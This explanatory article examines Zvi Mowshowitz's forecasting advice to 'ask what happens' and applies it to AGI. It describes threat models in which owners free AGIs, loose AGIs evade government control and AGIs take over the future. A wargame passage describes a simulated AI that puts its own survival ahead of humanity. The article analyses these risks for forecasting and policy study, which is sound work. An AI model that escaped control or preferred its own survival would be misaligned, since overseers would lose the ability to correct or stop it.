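# Zvi Mowshowitz's forecasting advice "To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens"

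## What the 2023 post says and why it was written

"To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens" is a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, published on 31 May 2023, about forecasting the consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. He explained the advice in the title in a companion post the same day, *The Crux List* (2023). He wrote that people predicting the future often ask how likely some outcome is under certain conditions, and that they would usually do better to describe the conditions and ask what happens. The advice matters most when forecasters have no similar past cases to count, as was true of AGI in 2023.

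Mowshowitz writes a blog about AI and reasoning. He has said on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that he used to bet on sports professionally. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that his first post after restarting the blog was about the difference between acting to get something done and acting to get credit for trying.

### The contest

Mowshowitz calls the prediction post a "contest entry" in *Stages of Survival* (2023). The archive of LessWrong (2023), a forum on rationality and AI, lists both among four posts by him at 18:30 UTC on 31 May, all about the risks of AGI. That was the last day to enter the AI Worldviews Contest, which Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, had opened the previous September.

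Open Philanthropy wanted considerations that might change its views on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. According to the EA Forum's page on the contest, Open Philanthropy paid a total of $225,000 to six winning entries, with first prizes of $50,000. Each essay had to address only one question. The question on risk was how likely humanity would be to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070.

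That is a request for a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened, such as the chance that a flight leaves late given that it is snowing. In symbols,

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y).

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2070 a 60% chance, and AGI by 2070 followed by a catastrophic loss of control a 6% chance, should answer 10%. Some entrants did answer with a number. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* used a quantitative model meant to cover every kind of catastrophe that AGI might bring. It estimated about 6% for loss-of-control catastrophes and another 6% for catastrophes in which nobody loses control of the AGI.

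Conditioning on an event also changes what a forecaster should believe about everything else. *Forecasting the way I think about it*, a post by a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, illustrates this with a policy that would pass only if the world were in serious trouble. The policy's passage is evidence of that trouble, so the probability of disaster given the policy is high even if the policy helps. The contest's condition works similarly. It excludes worlds where people are cautious enough to hold off building AGI, and those people might have handled AGI unusually well (though, as Mowshowitz notes in *Stages of Survival*, they might have become cautious because their technical problem was harder).

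The judges gave most weight to how well an entry brought out considerations that changed their beliefs, so entrants had a reason to look for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. For example, whether the roof leaks is a crux for a buyer who would otherwise take the house. In *Stages of Survival*, Mowshowitz says the prediction post concentrates on the questions most likely to change the particular minds that someone is trying to change. Those minds presumably included the judges'. The entry is also short, a nine-minute read by LessWrong's estimate, and the judges considered essays of more than 5,000 words harder to engage with.

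### Two questions about the same situation

*The Crux List*, which is much longer, is a nested list of hundreds of questions on which Mowshowitz was very unsure or had met strong disagreement, and where a new answer could plausibly change someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Many of the questions have the form "How likely is X under conditions Y?" He thinks such disagreements are worth noting, but he recommends that readers who want to figure things out keep Y, drop X, and ask what happens.

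One of his entries concerns a future controlled by competing AGIs, and whether they might keep humans around because they find them interesting, as Elon Musk has suggested. A forecaster who starts with that question has already chosen an ending and will spend the effort deciding whether it could come about. To ask what happens, the forecaster has to start with what the AGIs compete for, who ends up with the resources that people live on, and how an AGI that uses some of its own resources to keep people alive fares against rivals that use none. The forecaster may still conclude that humans survive, but has to reach that conclusion from the starting conditions.

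Mowshowitz contrasts two procedures. Backward chaining starts from an outcome and looks for a path to it. In forward reasoning, the forecaster takes a described situation and works out what follows, one step at a time. Mowshowitz objects that many questions about how likely something is come from hopeful thinking, or from a search for an ending that is not catastrophic.

He does not explain in that passage why the habit misleads, but the arithmetic is simple. Given any Y, the probabilities of all the distinct outcomes must add up to 1. Someone who studies only one outcome overlooks the paths to the others, so they can easily give it too high a probability. A long path can also seem more likely than it is, because each step looks plausible. If a good ending needs five things to go right, and each has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones did, the whole path has a probability of about 17%.

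Mowshowitz warns only against starting from a happy ending, but a person who starts from human extinction and looks for a route to it makes the same error. Anyone making a plan does have to chain backward from the goal, and Mowshowitz himself tells readers of *Stages of Survival* to think of a stable end state that is not catastrophic and chart a path to it. Backward chaining becomes an error when someone takes the existence of a path as evidence that the world will follow it. Mowshowitz also grants that other people's proposals are worth reading, since they contain ideas one has missed and objections one will have to answer.

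The first two sections of the list are about classification, such as whether a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe, whether an extinction that people choose, slowly and pleasantly, is one, and whether anyone has lost control of an AGI that does exactly what a malicious person orders. Mowshowitz cites a Twitter thread in which people disagreed strongly about most of twenty such concrete scenarios, and he suggests that assigning each future a relative value would be more correct than sorting futures into two bins. He says readers who care only about what happens can skip to the third section.

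This is good advice, because a single probability mixes the two disputes together. Two forecasters might expect the same events and still submit different probabilities to the contest, if one counts a comfortable but powerless humanity as a catastrophe and the other does not. When Open Philanthropy announced its question, one reader asked the organisers whether an existential catastrophe meant something close to extinction or any future much worse than it could have been.

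Leaving out X does not make Y any clearer, though, and several readers raised this in the comments under *The Crux List*. One wanted intelligence defined first. Another pointed out that people on LessWrong used "AGI" to mean at least two things. Some meant a machine that can reason about a wide variety of problems and learn new ones, and others meant a machine capable of wiping out all humans. The commenter thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, pretty much met the first definition already. Reasoning forward from "someone has built an AGI" will lead to very different conclusions depending on which definition is used. The method needs a situation described in enough detail that two people asking what happens are asking about the same thing.

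Simulating the people and organisations involved, move by move, is one way to find out what happens, and it suits situations in which the outcome depends on what they decide. Mowshowitz does not make it a rule for forecasters in *The Crux List*. Many of his questions there depend on somebody's choice, such as whether a laboratory that notices it is close to AGI will announce this or hide it, and how long people would be willing to shut down the internet to stop a runaway system. Other questions involve no actor, such as whether advanced nanotechnology is physically possible, which is a matter of physics and chemistry, and how hard robotics will prove, which is largely a matter of engineering.

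### Base rates and the view from inside

Forecasters who have a record of similar cases often start with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 3 of the last 20 bridges in a region opened on time, the base rate for on-time openings there is 15%. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the base rate, which gives the next bridge a 15% chance of opening on time. The inside view relies instead on the details and causes of the particular case, such as the bridge's soil, contractor and financing. Asking what happens in a described situation is mostly an inside-view method.

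AGI has no obvious set of comparable past cases. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected some candidates in *AI Reference Classes*, including the effects of human intelligence, of corporations and of the most advanced existing AI systems, but conceded that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which class a forecaster picks. Human intelligence went badly for many other species, so someone who treats it as the nearest precedent will make a more pessimistic forecast than someone who thinks of AGI as a new sort of corporation.

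Mowshowitz criticizes such shortcuts at the end of *Types and Degrees of Alignment* (2023), the remaining post of the four. He urges readers not to rely on "social cognition or normality heuristics" or on metaphors, and to think hard about concrete details and logical arguments. (Social cognition here is roughly the habit of settling a question by looking at what respected people believe, and a normality heuristic is the presumption that things will go on much as they have.) The last group of questions in *The Crux List* treats the same theme sarcastically. The questions include whether people can know things at all, and whether they can do so without the proper credentials. The final entry after them is simply "What happens?"

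Mowshowitz still uses precedent. Elsewhere in the list, he asks what history teaches about less intelligent things keeping control of more intelligent ones, and how well property rights have held up for people who had lost power. He treats past cases as evidence about a particular step in the reasoning, whereas someone taking a strict outside view would let them determine the answer.

*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, an essay from LessWrong's earlier years, recommends nearly the opposite habit. Its author tries to avoid asking "What will happen?" and instead asks whether a given possibility is allowed or prohibited, because the future is hard to predict and nobody should seem to be getting strong information about most aspects of it. The essay warns that being specific at all can bias a forecaster, compared with just imagining a typical case. Anyone who answers Mowshowitz's question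 with a single vivid story runs this risk. But the essay's remedy is to visualise more than one way the future could go, and Mowshowitz's question allows this, since it can have several answers, each with its own probability.

### Reception

The prediction post received 81 points and no comments on LessWrong. It scored highest of the four posts, ahead of *The Crux List*, which had 72 points and 19 comments. *Types and Degrees of Alignment* had 36 points and 10 comments. The lack of comments is weak evidence about how many people read the prediction post or what they thought of it, because the LessWrong entries were copies of posts on Mowshowitz's own blog.

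Under the list, a reader asked whether anything is a crux if everything is. Mowshowitz replied that in general the answer is no, and that he had written the list partly to show that addressing any single point would not settle a large share of the debates. If he was right, an essay meant to change particular minds had to be selective, which is how he described the prediction post.

The post did not win a prize. When Open Philanthropy named the six winners, Mowshowitz congratulated them on the EA Forum and predicted that all the entrants' and judges' work would go to waste by default. Nobody outside the panel could tell which arguments had persuaded the judges, which had only sharpened a disagreement and which the judges had mostly rejected. He opened six prediction markets on whether reviewing the winning essays would be a good use of his time. Based on the markets' forecasts, he read one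 of the essays and published a reply.

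## Working forward from a described situation: the method applied to AI

In *Stages of Survival*, Mowshowitz goes through a series of possible situations and asks whether the world could stay in each one. This is the closest he comes to demonstrating how to get from a described situation to a forecast, which he does not explain in *The Crux List*. The following procedure is a reconstruction based mostly on his reasoning in *Stages of Survival*.

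1. Fix the starting situation. This is Mowshowitz's explicit advice.
2. List the actors who could change the situation, with what each one wants and is able to do. Mowshowitz does this informally, without making it a rule.
3. Ask what each actor would do. The question is his, but putting it to one actor at a time is part of the reconstruction.
4. Update the situation to include the results. In *Stages of Survival*, this usually means moving to a different stage.
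5. Repeat with the new situation. Mowshowitz follows chains of this kind, but the explicit loop is reconstructed.
6. Stop when the situation is stable, or so uncertain that another round would be guesswork. Mowshowitz insists on stability. The allowance for uncertainty is an addition.

Suppose a city makes its buses free. People who used to walk start riding, the buses fill up, some commuters go back to their cars, and the city has to decide whether to buy more buses. A forecaster who stopped at the first effect would miss the crowding. If it is unclear whether the city would buy more buses, the forecaster can work through both cases and give each a probability.

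### Eight stages and three levels of access

Mowshowitz calls his scheme a "fake framework", meaning a simplification he found useful. He classifies the world by how far AGI has developed and how many people have access to it. In the table, a base model is the network produced by the main training run, and scaffolding is the software people build around it, such as tools and memory.

| Stage | Situation |
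|---|---|
| a | No existing base model could become an AGI without a new training run |
| b | A base model could become an AGI with enough scaffolding, but nobody knows how yet |
| c | Such a model exists, and people know how to do it |
| d | AGI exists, and humans control every capable one |
| e | Humans control some capable AGIs but not others |
| f | Most AGIs are outside human control, but humans still control the future |
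| g | AGIs control the future |
| h | AGIs also expand into space and take the resources they find |

He adds a number to most of the stages to show who has access to the technology. Roughly, 1 means one group has it, 2 means a few groups do, and 3 means it is available to many people. In d3, for example, many people have AGIs, and all the AGIs are under human control.

Mowshowitz thought in 2023 that the world was probably still in stage a. He expects it to drift toward later stages and wider access by default, and he thinks moving back is possible but often much harder. He tells readers to look for an end state that is an equilibrium, so a pleasant situation that will last only six months does not count.

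### What happens when many people own an AGI

The starting situation is d3, with the assumption that engineers have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims people intend. Anyone who wants to keep control of an AGI can do so. Mowshowitz asks what would stop this world from moving to e3, where some of the AGIs are loose.

Mowshowitz starts with the AIs' owners. Most may be happy to stay in control, but he argues that some will not be. People had already tried to "free" Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and others had said they would free AGIs when they got the chance. Elsewhere in the post, he also lists owners who loosen their control to gain an advantage, because it sounds like fun, or by mistake.

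The argument needs very few such people. Suppose that each of a million owners has a 1 in 100,000 chance of freeing an AGI in a given year, and that they decide independently. The probability that at least one does it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

A law that deterred nine out of ten of them would reduce this to about 63% a year, which is still above 99% over five years. With three owners instead of a million, and no law, it would be about 0.003% a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why Mowshowitz thinks ordinary deterrents would fail in d3 and finds it easier to picture a stable d1 or d2. Even those need something to stop access from spreading, such as a drastic act by the first group to have AGI or a permanently high cost of building it.

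He concludes that the only thing that would work in d3 itself is to make it impossible for most or all owners to free an AGI, even those who want to. He thinks this would be "super difficult". The alternative is to ban freeing AGIs and hunt down any that get free, but a world that is hunting escaped AGIs is already in e3.

The second round therefore starts in e3, with more actors. Governments would have to notice a loose AGI, decide to act, commit resources and coordinate with each other. Mowshowitz doubts all of this, and points out that releasing malware was not even automatically illegal when he wrote. A loose AGI could pay people to act for it, and the authorities might then be unable to tell which was in control. The AGIs still under control could help find the loose ones, but might have to obey laws that the loose ones ignore.

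None of this makes e3 a catastrophe, and it could be stable if humans kept control of a steady share of AGI capability. Mowshowitz suggests taxing loose AGIs heavily or cutting them off from opportunities, so that they compete with each other for a fixed pool of resources and have nothing left to grow with. He thinks this would take very strong international coordination and highly intrusive enforcement. Similar efforts against non-intelligent software have had limited success.

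A lot depends on which group grows faster. If loose AGIs start with 1% of all capability, and the ratio of loose to controlled capability rises by 50% a year, they will reach half of the total in a little over 11 years. At 10% a year it takes about 48 years, which leaves much more time to respond. If the ratio falls, they never reach half.

If humans cannot hold their share, the next stage Mowshowitz lists is f3, in which most AGIs are loose and people still run the world. He includes it for completeness but doubts it could last, since he sees little reason for the AGIs not to take over. His path therefore continues to g3, where many AGIs compete for control of the future. People would survive there only if something kept the AGIs from taking the resources people live on, even as the AGIs changed.

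### The same question in 2025

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Mowshowitz asked his question about a similar situation. He was discussing a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues on how humanity could gradually lose its influence without any sudden revolt by AI. He imagined that everyone has a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and that it obeys only its user, then asked, "So what happens?"

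He answers that companies, people and governments all have to put their AIs in charge, or lose to others who do. Human approval slows an AI down and makes its decisions worse, so the most effective way to get something is to give an AI that goal and let it gather resources on its own. Soon people no longer make the decisions at any level. This does not require the AIs to disobey anyone or conspire.

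This is a stronger version of the move from d3 to e3. The 2023 argument could rest on a few enthusiasts and careless owners, while in the 2025 argument ordinary competition pushes everyone the same way. But the newer argument holds only if human oversight is a large enough disadvantage to decide who wins, and if no government successfully requires it of all the competitors.

The economist Tyler Cowen was not convinced by the paper. He pointed out that a person already has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, but that this rarely happens because people do not collude well enough. He expected AIs to check each other in the same way. Mowshowitz replied that the argument never relied on collusion, and that checks and balances among humans do not keep monkeys alive. He also thought Cowen was assuming that people would own and therefore control every AI, whereas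 he expects many owners to give up that control.

### Steps a reader could reject

One commenter under *Stages of Survival* rejected the starting premise. The commenter suggested that an AGI might need half a data centre's worth of computation to provide the equivalent of one Einstein, and that improving itself might only double that. Such a world would look much like the present one, and few people could afford an AGI, so d3 would never arrive. Mowshowitz complains in the post about people who assert that AGIs will never outcompete humans but give no concrete reason. The commenter's reason, the cost of computation, is concrete and measurable.

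Someone could also accept d3 but deny that it leads to e3. On LessWrong, a commenter on Mowshowitz's 2025 post put their hopes in corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction and shutdown, but admitted that it was still a concept and far from a technical plan. Another commenter agreed, but suspected that Kulveit and colleagues would expect people to lose power even if everyone had a corrigible AI representing them. Although corrigibility stops an AI from escaping its owner's control, it may not stop the owner from telling the AI to run things alone.

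The speed of the process is also open to dispute. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts a slow loss of influence with an AI takeover or a coup, where it may be too late to respond once the danger is apparent. It argues that people will probably understand a gradual problem much better as it unfolds, and will have powerful AI to help. It also argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could increase people's effective control, so refusing might be a grave mistake. If that is right, moving to a later letter is not always a loss.

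On timing, Mowshowitz answers that some early steps are irreversible, and making AGI generally available may be one of them. He thought humanity might have run out of acceptable options when the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model anyone could download.

### Taking a model back: the order of June 2026

A recent case bears on his doubts about restricting access. Kahn (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from providing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

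Gulf News reported in *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* that Anthropic had released Fable widely that week but had tightly limited access to the more advanced Mythos because of cybersecurity fears. According to Anthropic's account, relayed by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities.

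The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

In Mowshowitz's scheme, Fable's availability went from level 3 to nothing almost at once, the kind of backward move he expected to be difficult. It was easy because Anthropic ran the model on computers under its control and customers only rented access. A customer could give such a model money and tell it to act alone, but the company could still turn it off. Nobody could turn off r1 that way, because people already had their own copies.

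So d3 needs a more detailed description. If people own copies of their AGIs, Mowshowitz's argument that somebody will free one is strong. If they rent AGIs from a few companies, preventing that is much more feasible than he suggests, provided that the companies keep their models secure and switch off the ones that customers set loose.

The order is weak evidence that governments would keep up such restrictions. It lasted less than three weeks and affected only Anthropic, which complied and whose other models stayed available. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the export rules fit the case poorly, partly because the same administration had rescinded a rule that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the government stayed involved in model releases. The think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created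 a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that the government's later framework for the most advanced models is voluntary in name only.

### When to stop asking

A writer called Sean makes a similar case for the question in the LessWrong post *And What Happens Next?* The post starts with a game in which the player runs an AI company and wins by achieving five "wonders", such as a cure for cancer, without releasing an uncontrolled AI. By the time the player wins, the company is usually very close to superintelligence, but the game ends as if the work were finished.

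Sean asks the same question of people who think there are many possible futures in which "only 90% of people die". If a rogue AI has killed 90% of the population, the survivors probably no longer control the planet, and Sean doubts they would live much longer. This is a good objection if the AI is still active and still has its reasons for killing people. It is weaker if the deaths came from a virus that a person made with an AI's help, because there may be nothing still trying to kill the survivors.

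A forecaster can't keep asking what happens next forever, so Sean borrows a stopping rule from chess programs. Counting pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading, since the next move may capture a queen. A program can instead use a quiescence search, which plays out captures and threats until the position is calm and only then evaluates it. Sean likewise recommends judging only futures that are relatively stationary, which is close to Mowshowitz's demand for an equilibrium.

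A commenter objected that stability is easy to overestimate in a world this complicated. Life and the economy are always changing, and a forecaster who considers only stable outcomes will ignore futures in which people keep coping with one problem after another. This is a reason to let the procedure end in uncertainty. A forecaster who can see only three years ahead should report a range of situations at that point, without calling any of them final.

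### Predicting an actor smarter than the forecaster

The main objection to the method is that nobody can work out the moves of an actor smarter than themselves, because a forecaster who could always find a superintelligence's best move would be just as intelligent. Mowshowitz partly concedes this when he says that people cannot fully anticipate a loose AGI smarter than they are.

The objection affects some steps more than others. The move from d3 to e3 depends on what human owners do, and the first response to a loose AGI depends largely on governments. Forecasters get human decisions wrong too, but not because the actors are too intelligent to predict. The objection becomes serious in e3, once loose AGIs are making their own plans, and more serious in g3.

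The usual reply is a chess example from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the world champion Garry Kasparov's level from that of an ordinary grandmaster, so he would have guessed the same next move for both. He could still predict that Kasparov would win a game between them. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport in an unfamiliar city can predict that they will arrive, but not which way the friend will turn at each intersection. If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, applies the argument to AI, with the chess program Stockfish in Kasparov's place. As an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

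Yudkowsky points out that this differs from working forward one step at a time. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by starting with their present positions and running a model forward, whereas the passenger can predict the destination without knowing where the drive begins. One commenter thought that imagining events step by step was a very bad way to predict anything that adjusts its actions to reach a goal. With a thermostat set to 20°C, for example, it is easy to predict the temperature of the room but hard to predict when the heating will come on.

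The reply assumes that the forecaster knows the goal. Chess players want to win, and the rules define winning. The passenger knows that the friend wants to get to the airport and is able to. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a future AGI will want, so a forecaster cannot tell from "it will get what it wants" whether people survive. Predicting that they will not requires another premise, such as that an AGI with almost any goal would find a use for the resources people depend on.

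Ability also has limits. Even the strongest chess program cannot win with only a king left on the board, so the starting position still matters. In g3, many AGIs compete with different goals, so they cannot all get what they want. The forecaster then has to ask which kinds of AGI would gain resources and which would lose them, as Mowshowitz does when he argues that caring about humans would be a competitive disadvantage.

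Predicting from an actor's goal differs from the backward chaining that Mowshowitz warns against, although both begin with an ending. A passenger predicts that the car will reach the airport because the driver wants to go there and knows the way. The passenger would make the same prediction even while hoping to miss the flight.

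## Scenarios and role-play exercises built on the same question

A scenario is a written and dated account of one way events could unfold. Readers can point out steps that do not follow, so its writer is less likely to skip a difficult step without noticing than someone who works out a future privately. Readers can also compare the scenario later with what happened. The drawback is that a scenario usually describes only one event at each step, whereas a forecaster thinking privately can assign probabilities to several possibilities.

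Several groups have used scenarios to study AI. There is no public evidence that Mowshowitz's post influenced any of them, and some of the main examples predate it.

### Planning without predicting

Companies and governments wrote scenarios long before anyone applied the method to AGI. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners thought through a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973. Classical scenario planners describe several futures, often without saying how likely each is, and check how a plan would fare in all of them.

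Suppose a ferry company is considering buying a large new ship. Its planners build four scenarios from two important uncertainties, the price of fuel and whether the government will build a bridge. If the ship would pay for itself in three scenarios but bankrupt the company in the fourth, they may decide to lease one instead, without estimating the chance of a bridge. But leasing could be a costly mistake if the government has no money for a bridge and the planners never checked.

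*Advanced AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five AI scenarios to help policymakers with present decisions. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In one, called the Plateau, AI hits technical limits, and the models of 2026 still make mistakes in basic reasoning. Real progress has been much faster, but this doesn't discredit the set, because the think tank never offered the Plateau as its forecast.

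Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a workshop planned for July 2026 for union leaders, companies and civil society groups. Participants would explore two versions of 2030, one with slow AI progress and one with fast, then work backward to what they would need to start doing in 2026. The organisers wanted people to discuss a concrete future instead of debating probabilities in the abstract.

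Other scenario writers try to predict accurately. *Utopia or Oblivion?*, an Irregular Warfare Center report on wargames and futures studies, contrasts Edward Cornish's approach, which analyses where major trends may lead and aims for accuracy, with Jim Dator's, which uses four alternative futures to unsettle people's assumptions. The best-known AI scenarios are closer to Cornish's approach.

### One year at a time

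In June 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* invited people to "Write down how AI will go down!" The workshop was a project of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Kokotajlo's own contribution, "What 2026 Looks Like", came out that August, more than a year before ChatGPT.

Kokotajlo explained his method to the journalist Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He started from the present and wrote the most plausible next year he could think of. Then he took that year as given and wrote the one after it. Each entry is therefore a forecast conditional on all the earlier ones. The whole story is much less likely to come true than any single entry, and he did not expect every detail to happen.

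Many of the steps were about engineering. Models in 2021 could predict text, and the obvious next step was to train them to produce useful text, which gives a chatbot. Developers could then let the chatbot write notes to itself before answering, and later have several AIs call on each other and review each other's work. Kokotajlo called these groups "bureaucracies", and most people would now call them agent frameworks. Mowshowitz recommended this kind of forward reasoning two years later.

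Writing the story also led Kokotajlo to ask what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings, which he had not thought to ask before. He imagined that users would keep asking, that the first answers would embarrass the companies, and that the companies would then train their models to give better ones. A forecaster working through a fixed list of questions could easily have missed this question.

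Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a related method called nearcasting in 2022. A nearcaster tries to answer strategic questions about advanced AI by assuming it arrives in a world much like today's. Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, that could probably build, within about a year, an AI able to transform the world. He supposed that Magma could delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a rival overtaking it, and planned to ask what Magma should do.

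In Mowshowitz's terms, Karnofsky put his effort into describing Y, the starting conditions. He did not think Y was especially likely, and he acknowledged that a world so close to transformative AI would probably have changed a lot already. But a familiar world is easier to reason about, and people can repeat the exercise every few years to see whether their conclusions change.

### How "What 2026 Looks Like" turned out

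In the most detailed outside grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) found 35 predictions in the entries for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 totally correct. By his yearly counts, another 9 were ambiguous or partly correct and 7 were wrong, although his totals line lists 8 and 6. The share that was totally correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

This is impressive for a story written in 2021, but Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after sharing them with Eli Lifland, a co-author of Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027. Lifland did not check every prediction carefully or endorse all the scores.

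Spicer had the impression that technical predictions did better than those about society. Kokotajlo's review with Collier partly supports this. Kokotajlo had foreseen AI agents and the American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected the restrictions two years later than they came. He had also expected a flood of AI propaganda that would divide the internet into ideological camps, and he now thinks he basically got that wrong.

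He also made technical mistakes, such as expecting companies to train agents on games like Diplomacy, and he overestimated how fast the industry would build chip factories. The pattern still matters for Mowshowitz's method because many steps in *Stages of Survival* depend on how governments and owners behave.

### AI 2027 and its exercises

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a longer scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. They wrote it in the same step-by-step way and also drew on trends, wargames and comments from experts.

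The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and AI advances to superintelligence during 2027. A committee then votes on whether to slow down. The story has one ending in which the committee votes no and everyone dies, and another in which it votes yes and people go on to settle the solar system.

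The two endings of AI 2027 answer somewhat different questions. AI 2027 describes the second as a best guess about how humanity could "successfully muddle through", so that ending chains backward from a good outcome. Having two endings does not mean each has a 50% chance.

People can also play the story out. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes an exercise with about a dozen players and a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. One person played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. AI abilities improved at the pace described in AI 2027, but the players chose what their characters did.

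Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. He pointed out that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. Role-play does not remove the difficulty of predicting an actor smarter than oneself. The facilitator also has to decide, often quickly, whether an unexpected plan would work.

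Role-play makes it harder to overlook an actor. A person writing alone has to remember what the Chinese government wants while also thinking about OpenBrain, Congress and the AI. In an exercise, each of them can have a player who thinks only about that role. Other groups have adapted the format. For Sentient Futures' *AGIxAnimals Wargame*, organisers first ran the AI 2027 exercise unchanged, then rewrote it to explore what AGI would mean for animals, with players representing meat producers, advocates and AI companies.

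An older game, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising*, comes from researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), its developers reported that technology firms in the game generally end up in a race. The firms emphasise safety to governments but often give it lower priority internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes take military action to stop the leader.

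Such patterns are only weak evidence about the real world, because the designers choose the actors and the rules, and players who have heard of an AI race may act one out. An exercise can still be good practice for people who may face similar decisions. In the Day After AGI exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants simulate a meeting of senior national security officials and recommend how the US government should respond to an AI crisis.

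### How AI 2027 is turning out

AI 2027's authors have graded it by estimating how fast the world is moving compared with the story. If a quantity doubles in six months in the story but takes eight in reality, the pace is 75%.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted, and found most of the other predictions on schedule. The pace varied a lot between measures. AI 2027 predicted that scores on a test of fixing real software problems would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

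In the latest grading, from August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate that events are moving at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. At 75%, a company would by mid-2027 have an AI that it valued more than all its human programmers. The estimate may be higher partly because they dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also described the section on mid-2026 as "more of a miss". They saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a high priority, as it has by then in the story.

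FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress, contributed to the original AI 2027 timelines. Its median date for AIs that surpass the best human programmers was 2032. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved that forecast to 2031, partly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed this to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and in AI 2027 a model becomes a good hacker in much the same way.

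The author admitted that a story is hard to score because it is unclear how many details were right or how close they were. Picking out parallels afterwards makes any story look more accurate. In AI 2027, for example, people who sympathise with AI safety lose their positions inside a company. FutureSearch compares this with the US government's blacklisting of Anthropic, a politically similar but different event.

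These grades all concern the early part of the story. They are good evidence that its authors understood where the technology was going, but much weaker evidence about the endings. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI 2027 involves more technological transitions than his 2021 story, which probably makes it harder to predict.

### Testing a policy with a story

In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommended using the method on policy proposals. It asks people to write a plausible scenario in which their proposal makes the world better. They have to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could do better by changing course. Mowshowitz also asked for an equilibrium, but he wanted an end state that would last, while this test applies throughout the scenario.

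The essay lists six kinds of flaw that the exercise can expose.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Empty appeals to popular values | Calling for democratic, multinational AGI development without saying how it would work |
| Bad analogies | Retraining workers as in past waves of automation, when AGI could do the new jobs too |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI with no plan for using the lead |
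| Optimistic assumptions | A treaty that no country tries to escape |
| Inconsistencies | A pause that depends on inspection technology nobody has built |
| Missing the main problem | Relying on liability law when a company must choose between an unsafe AI and losing a race |

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty to pause before either has AIs that outperform the best programmers. A short proposal can end there, but a scenario has to describe what happens the next month. Both governments would still like to be ahead and would suspect each other, so each would have a reason to carry on in secret.

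Suppose that a secret lead is worth three times as much to a government as it would lose by getting caught. If p is the probability of getting caught, cheating pays on average when

3(1 − p) > p,

or whenever p is below 75%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a treaty may need very good inspections, and a scenario has to explain where those come from.

The essay's writers ran into this problem while working on their next scenario. They wanted the two countries to agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed their real-world policy priorities.

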